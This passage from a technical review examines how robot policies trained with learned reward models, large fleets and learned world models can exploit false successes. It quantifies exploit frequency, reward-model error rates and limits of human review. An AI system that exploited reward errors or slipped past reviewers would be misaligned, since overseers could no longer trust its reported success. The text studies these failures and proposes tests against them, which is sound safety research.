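The newest fleets start with a general-purpose policy that can already attempt the task, so they need fewer episodes than the grasping robots did. *π∗0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced a training method called RECAP and used it to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. RECAP collects a batch of episodes, trains on everything gathered so far, and repeats. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, packed shoes and made drinks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots per task, and all 96 to pack a phone and its accessories into a box.

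| Training run | Practice data | Source of the success signal |
|---|---|---|
| *π∗0.6*, T-shirts and shorts | 600 episodes in two rounds | Human raters |
| *π∗0.6*, box assembly | 1,920 episodes in two rounds, 720 of them with possible human corrections | Human raters |
| Wang and colleagues, eight tasks | About 60 robot-hours in four hours | Success or failure at the end of each episode |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packaging | 9,834 episodes in one day, or 660 robot-hours | Operators |

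The phone-packaging run shows how premise 3, that physical robots collect few episodes, can fail for a fleet. Each robot completed about 102 episodes on average, similar to the number in many single-robot studies, but all 96 shared one policy, which learned from nearly 10,000 episodes. An exploit with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each episode would have had a 1% chance of appearing on any given robot and a 63% chance of appearing somewhere in the fleet.

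Fleets also save a lot of time. Outside the lunch break, the 96 robots completed about 24 episodes per minute. They could collect the 5,040 episodes of a drawer training run in three and a half hours, compared with roughly 130 hours for a single robot. At the fleet's daily rate, they would match Thompson's 250,000 evaluations in about 25 days. In a smaller test in *SOP* (2026), another system for training policies on several robots, the time needed to reach 80% success fell roughly in proportion as the number of robots rose from one to four.

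The policy's success rate in the phone-packaging run rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials, on two robots that had collected none of the training data. This is strong evidence that more physical practice can help, but the run didn't test a learned reward. Operators labeled every episode, and the policy imitated actions only from those they marked as successes. A robot could have exploited these labels only by doing something that an operator mistook for packing a phone.

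Even with human labels, training with only eight robots lowered success on phone packaging and stool assembly below the starting level. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that smaller fleets may not have collected a wide enough range of successful behavior. As with Bakshi and Bose's planner, true success fell even though there was no learned reward to exploit.

The laundry experiments in *π∗0.6* show that extra practice can remove an unwanted behavior when the labels mark it as a failure. The starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 episodes each, in which a fold counted as a success only if the collar faced up, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A reward model that ignored the collar would have accepted both folds, and the same 1,200 episodes could have left the behavior unchanged or made it more common.

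#### Fleets with learned rewards

Some fleets do practice with a learned reward. *Learning from Fleet Experience* mentions work by Ghasemipour and colleagues, who used a network that predicts how many steps remain to build rewards and detect success, so that robots could practice with limited supervision. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve from their own experience, lists this system alongside RECAP's human raters and HIL-SERL's task-specific classifier.

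Let d_t be the number of steps that the network predicts are left at time t. A reward based on the change in this prediction adds up over an episode to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T.

Ignoring discounting, the total reward depends only on the network's first and last predictions, so a robot can't collect extra reward by hovering in a promising position. It can still earn a high total by ending in a position the network wrongly scores as almost finished. If the same network is also used to detect success, one error can both raise the reward and end the episode.

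Nobody appears to have published the false-positive rate of a frozen general-purpose reward model when physical robots train against it for thousands of episodes. The large-budget runs in the table relied on people or on labels of the final outcome, while the clearest mistakes by general-purpose reward models on physical robots came from runs of tens to hundreds of episodes. The fleet results show that premise 3 no longer holds for every laboratory, but they don't show how bad exploitation becomes when that premise fails.

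Fleets can also leave people less time to watch and correct each robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained policies partly on human corrections, and larger fleets eventually stopped helping on two of the five tasks and hurt performance on a third. The paper suggests that one reason may have been people's limited capacity to monitor and correct the robots. Replacing the operators' labels with a learned reward would save more work, but operators would lose another chance to notice an exploit.

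### More learning from each episode

A robot can also exploit its reward more without a larger budget if it learns more from each episode. PPO, the algorithm in the main drawer experiments, uses each batch for a few updates and then discards it. Many methods for real robots instead keep past actions in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly train on random samples from it.

Suppose the robot falsely earns a reward when the buffer contains M₀ recorded steps, and training ends when it contains M₁. If the algorithm makes K updates after every new step, each with B randomly chosen examples, it will use the false reward about

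K · B · log(M₁/M₀)

times. With ten updates per step, 256 examples per update and a false reward halfway through the run, that comes to about 1,800 uses. A rare mistake can therefore have a lasting effect on a policy that makes it only once.

Reusing data can sharply reduce the number of times a policy must encounter an exploit before it learns to repeat it, but it doesn't change the chance of the first encounter. Better sample efficiency therefore weakens the protection from a small sample budget most for exploits that the policy already uses or can approach gradually.

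In the phone-packaging experiments, success depended heavily on how the algorithm used the data. With 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7% success when the algorithm gave extra weight to successful episodes that resembled recent failures, but only 64.2% when it sampled all successes equally, with the other settings unchanged. This 22.5-point difference is larger than the 11.6 points gained by going from 16 robots to 96.

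That method could be particularly vulnerable to false positives. It takes up to three seconds of video from near the end of a failed episode, compares the images and joint positions with those in successful episodes, and gives the closest matches, typically ten, more weight in training. If a reward model had marked some failures as successes, those recordings would often be among the closest matches because they would resemble other failures. The operators' labels prevented this as long as the labels were accurate.

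Some value estimates also give rare successes extra influence. Wang and colleagues predict a range of possible values for each situation and train toward a high percentile of those values, so that occasional successes aren't lost in the average. If nine out of ten recorded actions have an estimated value of 0 and the tenth has a value of 1, the average is 0.1 but the 95th percentile is 1. This helps the robot learn a difficult task if the tenth action really succeeded, but teaches it to repeat a mistake if the success was a false positive. Their method uses a lower percentile when the values are widely spread, which should reduce this risk.

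Sample efficiency has improved much since the 2018 grasping experiments, which used about 600,000 grasps. DSRL needed about 40 episodes to teach an arm to put a cube in a bowl. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the grasping policy learned from scratch to handle about 1,000 different objects, while DSRL steered a policy that already had some skill. Still, greater sample efficiency also lets robots learn exploits from fewer attempts.

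### Can the reward model keep up?

More practice also produces more failures that people can label, so the reward model can improve along with the policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models* recommends keeping every episode, including the failures. Whether exploitation grows then depends on whether people correct the reward model's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them regularly.

People need few labels to find a common exploit. If they review 300 randomly chosen episodes that the reward model passed and find no failures, the share of false successes is probably below 1%. A larger fleet doesn't require more reviews, since 300 give the same assurance about a million episodes as about 1,000. An exploit also gets easier to find as it spreads. If it appears in one of every 10,000 passed episodes, a review of 300 would probably miss it, but if it appears in 10%, the review would find about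 30 examples.

Timely review is harder to guarantee. Wang and colleagues send a new policy to the robots every 50 training steps, so the policy can change many times before anyone reviews a video. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the rewarded word "copper" came to dominate the model's output after 5,760 answers. The phone-packaging fleet would complete that many episodes in four hours, and its algorithm might need fewer, so a review at the end of the day could come too late.

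Training in batches gives people more time to check the labels. RECAP collects several hundred episodes before it changes the policy, so someone could review them between rounds. It also trains each new policy from the original pretrained model rather than from the previous round's policy, to avoid drift, according to *π∗0.6*. If engineers relabeled the false successes before retraining, the next policy wouldn't inherit the exploit, though the relabeled recordings would still be in the data.

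Reusing old recordings speeds up the correction of reward errors as well as their exploitation, because a better reward model can rescore the recordings without using the robot. Kalashnikov and colleagues use new success detectors to turn old episodes into training data for new tasks. The same approach could correct thousands of past scoring errors after people label far fewer episodes.

It is less certain that a repaired reward model will detect the next exploit. The verifier in the drawer study remained reliable throughout a full training run, but it judged only one task. General-purpose models must judge many, which is harder. Liang and colleagues found that VLAC-Cut, which was trained on failures and recoveries, was the best single-camera specialized model at detecting lost progress, but it still gave false credit to half of the plausible-looking failures. Larger versions of a reward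 model also scored about the same as smaller ones, so size alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

More labels may also bring diminishing returns, as they did in the language-model experiments by Aouad and colleagues. That result assumes that the answers being compared are chosen at random. Labeling the current policy's false successes could help much more, because those are the behaviors that training is about to reinforce.

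A fleet of robots could test this with three training runs from the same starting policy. One would use a frozen reward model, another would retrain the reward model every few hundred episodes on newly labeled failures, and a third would use human labels throughout. In each run, people would review a random sample of the episodes scored as successes, and the frozen run's sample would not be used for training. If false successes became more common only with the frozen model, more practice would increase reward exploitation mainly when the reward model isn't updated. If they also became more common with the retrained model, new exploits would be appearing faster than people could label them.

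## What changes when policies train inside learned world models

A learned world model provides more episodes by predicting them instead of adding robots to a fleet, but its errors give a policy something new to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed this in *World Models*, using a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a network to predict the game, and then trained a controller entirely in the predicted game. The controller learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing. At one setting, it survived about 2,090 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than a random player.

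The reward correctly counted the steps survived in both the predicted game and the real one, so the gap between the two scores came entirely from the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber narrowed it by making the predictions more random, so that a trick that worked in one episode often failed in the next. At the best setting, the controller survived about 920 steps in the predicted game and 1,090 in the real one. They had to test in the real game to find that setting, because too much randomness lowered the real score again.

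### From a hundred real episodes to thousands of imagined ones

Robot systems now do the same with predicted camera video. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, trained an arm to fit a square block onto a stick with 5 millimeters of clearance. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a starting policy on 200 demonstrations and run it on the robot for 128 episodes.
2. Fit a video-prediction model to those episodes, and train a success classifier on them too.
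3. Give the policy a few real camera images. It chooses eight movements, the world model predicts the next eight frames, and the policy chooses its next movements from those frames, until the episode ends.
4. Have the classifier mark the finished video as a success or a failure.
5. Compare eight such *imagined episodes* from the same starting images, using GRPO, and make the successful behavior more likely.
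6. After many rounds, test the policy on the robot.

Here every score changes the policy, so errors can build up from one update to the next. The policy stayed fixed in the earlier experiment, where Robometer ranked imagined futures.

At the batch size Zhu and colleagues used, one GRPO update takes at least 512 episodes, four times as many as they collected on the robot. In *WoVR+*, Zhou and colleagues collected 120 real episodes for each of six tasks, then ran 50 updates with 512 imagined episodes each. The policy trained on 25,600 imagined episodes, compared with 720 real ones. At the pace of the cable-routing session in *Mulligan*, a robot would have to work continuously for about four weeks to collect 25,600 episodes. An exploit with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each episode has a 7% chance of appearing at least once in 720 episodes and a 92% chance in 25,600.

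Imagined episodes still take time to compute. The three-camera world model in WoVR+ generated about nine frames per second, slightly slower than the robot's ten. The advantage of imagined episodes is that many can run at once, with no scene to reset. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the WMPO method on five of their own tasks. Training took 547 minutes on average, compared with 83 minutes for HIL-SERL on the physical arm. But a laboratory can shorten the computation by buying more processors, which would not make a robot arm move faster.

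When a policy trains inside a learned world model, the number of physical episodes no longer limits how much the policy can search, but it does limit how accurate the model can be. On four simulated tasks, Zhu and colleagues raised average success from 33.6% to 47.1% with a world model fitted to 128 episodes, and to 57.6% with one fitted to 1,280. Although a small physical budget gives the policy fewer chances to find an exploit in ordinary training, it can leave more errors to exploit in a world model.

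### Successes that could not happen

A policy trained inside a world model can still exploit the reward model. If the reward model accepts any open drawer, the policy gets full reward for opening the wrong one, even when the world model predicts the outcome accurately. The policy can also exploit errors in the predictions. For example, the world model might predict that the drawer opens even though the gripper slips past the handle. A reward model that correctly recognizes an open drawer will then reward a movement that would leave the real drawer shut.

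Let b be the share of failing attempts that the world model wrongly shows as successes. As before, ρ⁺ is the reward model's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ its false-negative rate. If the errors are independent, an attempt that would fail on the robot earns a reward with probability

b(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − b)ρ⁺.

With b at 10%, ρ⁺ at 2% and ρ⁻ at 5%, this comes to 11.3%. A perfect reward model would lower it only to 10%. The world model's errors may also cause reward model errors, because a smeared or half-vanished object in a predicted frame may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The classifier in WMPO counts an episode as a success if any eight-frame stretch looks like one, so a brief glitch can produce a false success.

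Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.95 for this classifier. F1 combines precision, the share of passed episodes that really succeeded, with the share of successes that pass. A score of 0.95 still allows a precision as low as 90%, and it doesn't measure errors in the world model. In one of their robot episodes, the block jammed on the stick at the last moment, but the predicted video didn't show the jam, so even a flawless classifier would have passed it.

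They found such cases rare on held-out episodes. That is reassuring about the starting policy's behavior, but training can make a rare error common if the policy can cause it. Their sampling rule could speed this up. GRPO gets no training signal when all eight episodes in a group get the same score, so the method discards those groups and samples more. Suppose the policy never truly succeeds from some starting image, but one imagined episode in 1,000 shows a false success. The method then keeps about one group in 125, and every group it keeps contains a false success. A robot would need about 1,000 attempts to produce one such group, whereas a world model can generate that many episodes overnight.

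World models can also be biased toward success. Zhu and colleagues point out that public robot recordings and expert demonstrations contain few failures, so a model fitted only to them can't predict failures reliably. Xue and colleagues measured how closely predicted video matched held-out robot video, using a standard decibel scale where higher is better. The model scored 10.3 after training on demonstrations alone, and 29.7 when the training data also included the policy's own attempts, which contained failures and recoveries.

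Image quality is a poor guide to whether a world model's predictions are accurate. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had people label 50 predicted clips, and 18 of them departed from what really happened. A standard image-quality score ranked an inaccurate clip below an accurate one only 31% of the time, so the inaccurate clips tended to score better. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot world models, found a similar mismatch in models that also predict touch. One model's touch predictions resembled the recordings more closely than another's, but it never inserted an HDMI plug, while the other succeeded 70% of the time.

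### Gains on physical robots

Despite these risks, several systems have improved performance on real robots. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) trained a policy in a world model built from public recordings and used GPT-4o to judge whether each predicted video showed success. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026), the predecessor of WoVR+, used a small image classifier as the reward. The table gives average success on the robot before and after training. The episode counts exclude demonstrations.

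| Study | Robot tasks | Real episodes used to fit the world model | Before | After | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, WMPO | Block onto stick | 128 | 53% | 70% | 30 |
| Sharma and colleagues, World-Gymnast | Two drawer tasks, two eggplant tasks | Public recordings | 29% | 68% | 200 |
| Jiang and colleagues, WoVR | Three tasks on a Franka arm | 360 | 51% | 80% | 90 |
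| Jiang and colleagues, WoVR | Three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm | 570 | 16% | 29% | 90 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WoVR+ | Six one-arm and two-arm tasks | 720 | 39% | 56% | 120 |

These are true successes on hardware, so exploitation can't explain them. The WMPO result is the weakest, with a gain of only five trials out of 30. The largest gains are on two tasks that World-Gymnast didn't train on, where it raised success from 8% to 78% for putting an eggplant in a basket and from 4% to 72% for putting it in a sink. A policy that had mainly learned to exploit prediction errors couldn't have done this.

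In a predicted scene from World-Gymnast, the starting policy picked up the wrong cup when told to put the blue one on a plate, and the trained policy picked up the right one. This is a small piece of evidence that training in a world model needn't make wrong-object failures worse if the reward model can tell the objects apart.

Sharma and colleagues compared their method with training in a conventional simulator built to match the same robot, which led to 45% success on average. The simulated policy succeeded so rarely at first that the researchers gave it partial rewards for intermediate steps. Because the two runs differed in their rewards as well as their physics, the comparison is only weak evidence that learned predictions are less exploitable than handwritten physics. They also warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" and call for safety checks before deployment.

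A policy can also do well in a world model and badly on the robot. Xue and colleagues trained each WMPO policy until it stopped improving in the world model. On the robot, WMPO succeeded in 90% of trials at pressing a toaster button but in only 23% at moving a ring from one peg to another. HIL-SERL succeeded in 10% of trials on the ring task, so the world model's predictions still had some value. Jin and colleagues also found in their benchmark that training in world models improved policies' performance in a simulator, but "severe reality gaps" remained in prolonged contact and in transfer to physical robots.

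### Imagined success against true success

Before-and-after results can't show whether imagined success outpaced real success during training. The WoVR experiments provide the nearest robot counterpart of an overoptimization curve. Jiang and colleagues plotted imagined success during training alongside success in LIBERO, a household manipulation simulator that stood in for the real environment. Imagined success could keep rising for a while as success in LIBERO lagged further behind. The gap narrowed when they refitted the world model to the improved policy's behavior.

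Exploitation of the world model should produce a widening gap like this one. But true success lagged without falling, so the plot resembles only the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in language models.

One experiment shows a sign of a later decline. Chen and colleagues trained policies in a fixed world model and tested them in LIBERO at three points. These are the results for their version without protection against bad predictions.

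| Task group | Starting policy | 80 steps | 120 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% | 64.0% |

On the Object tasks, success rose and then fell by 4.6 points, but remained well above its starting level. If each figure comes from 500 test episodes, the drop is only about one and a half standard errors. Success on the other two groups of tasks was still improving when training stopped. If the world model is accurate enough, a policy's success may not peak before training ends.

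WoVR+ provides stronger evidence of that. In a simulator called RoboTwin, Zhou and colleagues tested a policy after every ten updates in the world model. On a task of adjusting a bottle, true success from 256 random starting positions rose from 70.7% to 77.0%, 80.9%, 86.3%, 88.3% and 91.8%. When they trained the same policy against the same reward model directly in the simulator, with no limit on episodes, it reached 94.5%, so errors in the world model reduced success by at most a few points. On a bell-pressing task, the gap between the two training methods was about five points.

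How the policy explored made a large difference. In those runs, random variation shifted a whole block of the policy's movements in the same direction. When each movement varied independently, the arm jittered in ways the world model predicted badly. With independent variation, success on the bottle task was only 74.2% after 50 updates with the same world model and reward, and it was below the starting rate at two of the five checkpoints. Both runs used the same number of imagined episodes, so that number can't explain the difference.

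Before any reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues also compared the world model's predictions with results on a physical robot. They ran two policies on three tasks, with 120 imagined and 120 real episodes for each combination, starting both sets from the same images. Imagined and real success rates correlated at 0.97 across the six combinations. This is good evidence that the world model could be used to evaluate ordinary policies. It is weaker evidence about policies trained inside the model, because Bakshi and Bose showed with a simulated planner that a reward model could rank ordinary plans well and still fail on the plans that a search selected.

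Comparing imagined and real success after every ten updates would provide the missing data on how the gap changes during training for a physical robot. If imagined success were 90% and real success 60%, 30 real trials at a checkpoint would usually be enough to detect the gap. Five checkpoints would take 150 episodes, about as many as the researchers already collect to fit the world model for one task.

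### Short predictions from real images

Most of these systems are designed to keep predictions accurate, for example by predicting only short stretches. A world model uses its own output as input for the next prediction, so small errors accumulate. Suppose each eight-frame prediction has a 2% chance of introducing an error that changes the outcome. A 700-step episode needs 88 predictions and has a 17% chance of avoiding such errors, while a 256-step episode needs 32 and has a 52% chance.

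WoVR therefore starts some imagined episodes from recorded images taken just before the policy tends to fail. Without this, average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. The effect was larger in WoVR+, where a two-armed robot packed a phone into a box in four stages lasting about 700 steps. Predictions that began at the start of the task increasingly overestimated how often the robot would finish the later stages, and objects in them sometimes drifted or disappeared. Starting from real images at the beginning of each stage kept predictions closer to the robot's record.

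On the physical robot, the starting policy packed the phone in 30% of trials. Training on full-length imagined episodes with a reward for each stage raised this to 55%, while training on short predictions that started equally often from each of the four stages raised it to 75%. When the short predictions started from each stage only as often as the policy normally reached it, success was 20%. The robot then closed the lid in just 4 of the 18 trials that reached that stage, compared with 6 of 7 for the starting policy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to too little practice on the last stage. True success can therefore fall after training in a world model for reasons other than exploitation.

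Zhu and colleagues instead predict whole episodes. They argue that short predictions make reward hacking more likely because a reward model can't easily tell from an unfinished attempt whether the task will succeed. WoVR+ avoids this problem by training a separate classifier to recognize the end of each stage, but someone must define and label the stages. If a short episode had no clear end point, partial progress would again be hard to judge.

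Short predictions limit how far an error can grow within an episode, which should rule out exploits that depend on a long series of bad frames. But they don't limit the number of episodes, so the policy can still exploit a false success that fits into a few predicted frames, such as a block that slides down a stick when it should jam, every time it starts from a nearby image. Shorter episodes also let the policy practice the exploit more often for the same computation. With stage starts, one update of the phone-packing policy took 28 minutes instead of 121.

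### Refitting the world model

As a policy trains, its movements become less like those in the world model's data. Refitting the world model to new real episodes corrects some of the resulting errors, including those the policy has started to exploit. In LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues added 1,000 episodes to an initial 1,500. Average success rose from 75.8% to 77.5% when the new episodes came from the starting policy, and to 82.5% when they came from the partly trained policy. The partly trained policy's episodes helped more because they covered the behavior that training was reinforcing.

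Sharma and colleagues had a similar result on hardware. After they refitted their world model with about 100 real episodes per task, a policy trained in it closed a drawer in 95% of trials, up from 62%. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly collected 128 simulated episodes, refitted their world model and trained the policy in it, and success at stacking blocks kept improving.

Refitting the world model can restore a limit on reward exploitation, depending on how often it happens. WoVR refitted its world model once in LIBERO and never on its physical robots. WoVR+ trained its six-task policy for all 50 updates without new robot data. Refitting that world model after every ten updates would allow 5,120 imagined episodes between corrections, slightly more than in a full run of the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues. A single refit only delays exploitation, since the policy can turn to the remaining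 errors. Regular refits tie imagined training to physical data again, because each batch of imagined episodes then requires some robot time.

However, refitting the world model leaves the reward model unchanged. If the reward model counts opening the wrong drawer as success, it will still do so when a better world model predicts those openings more accurately. Exploits of the world model tend to fail on the robot, where a person can notice that success is lower than predicted. But if the world model is accurate, an exploit of the reward model will also earn reward on the robot. People could catch both kinds of exploit by labeling the real episodes collected for each refit and retraining the reward model on them too.

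### Discounting doubtful predictions

HaWMPO keeps the world model fixed and lowers the reward for predictions that seem unreliable. Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate an error score H, from 0 for a faithful clip to 1 for a badly wrong one. The reward R then becomes

(1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The network separated accurate from inaccurate clips well, ranking a randomly chosen inaccurate clip as less reliable 94% of the time. With α = 0.3, success on the Spatial tasks after 200 steps was 77.2%, compared with 69.2% without the penalty. On the Object tasks, success stayed at about 52–53% at all three checkpoints instead of rising and falling. On the Goal tasks, the penalty slightly lowered success unless α was 1.

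Under this formula, a mild penalty can't stop exploitation. At α = 0.3, a completely false success still receives a reward of 0.7, while a correctly scored failure receives 0. GRPO also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If the false success is the only success in the group, lowering its reward from 1 to 0.7 leaves every weight in the group unchanged. The penalty has an effect only when the group also contains more reliable successes. The error score comes from a learned network, so a policy could in principle find false successes that the network fails to flag.

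On a physical G1 humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the starting policy in 27. The order is the same as in simulation, but HaWMPO's lead of three trials over WoVR is too small to show that the penalty helped on the robot.

WMPO and World-Gymnast also remove the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves during training. Zhu and colleagues removed it to save memory and encourage new behavior. A short hardware run can limit that movement too, but in a world model the only limit is when researchers choose to stop, and choosing well requires tests outside the world model.

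### Real practice alongside imagined practice

WorldSample keeps the robot practicing throughout training. It also creates imagined attempts by changing the movements in a recorded attempt and predicting what would have happened. The changes scale each type of movement by up to 20% and add a little noise, so the imagined attempts stay close to real ones. A reward model labels the imagined attempts, which make up at most 30% of the training data. Their share is lower early on, while the policy is uncertain. New real attempts also update the world model.

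Across five tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL and 69% for WMPO. They needed an average of 23,000 steps on the robot, compared with 56,000 for HIL-SERL. In a block-insertion task, Xue and colleagues removed the controls on imagined data. The policy still learned the task, but more slowly, reaching 86% success after 32,000 steps, compared with 95% after 10,000 steps with the controls. When they removed only the gradual schedule, success was 61%, but that run lasted only 18,000 steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the schedule from that of training time.

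Real practice dilutes the imagined data and also corrects the world model's errors. If the policy learns a movement that succeeds only in the world model, the robot soon tries it and fails, and the failure enters the training data. Fresh grasps corrected overestimated actions in the same way in the large grasping experiments. The physical budget then limits exploitation of the world model again, because the policy can't move far from what the robot has tried. Real practice still doesn't catch errors in the reward model, because the same model also scores the real attempts.
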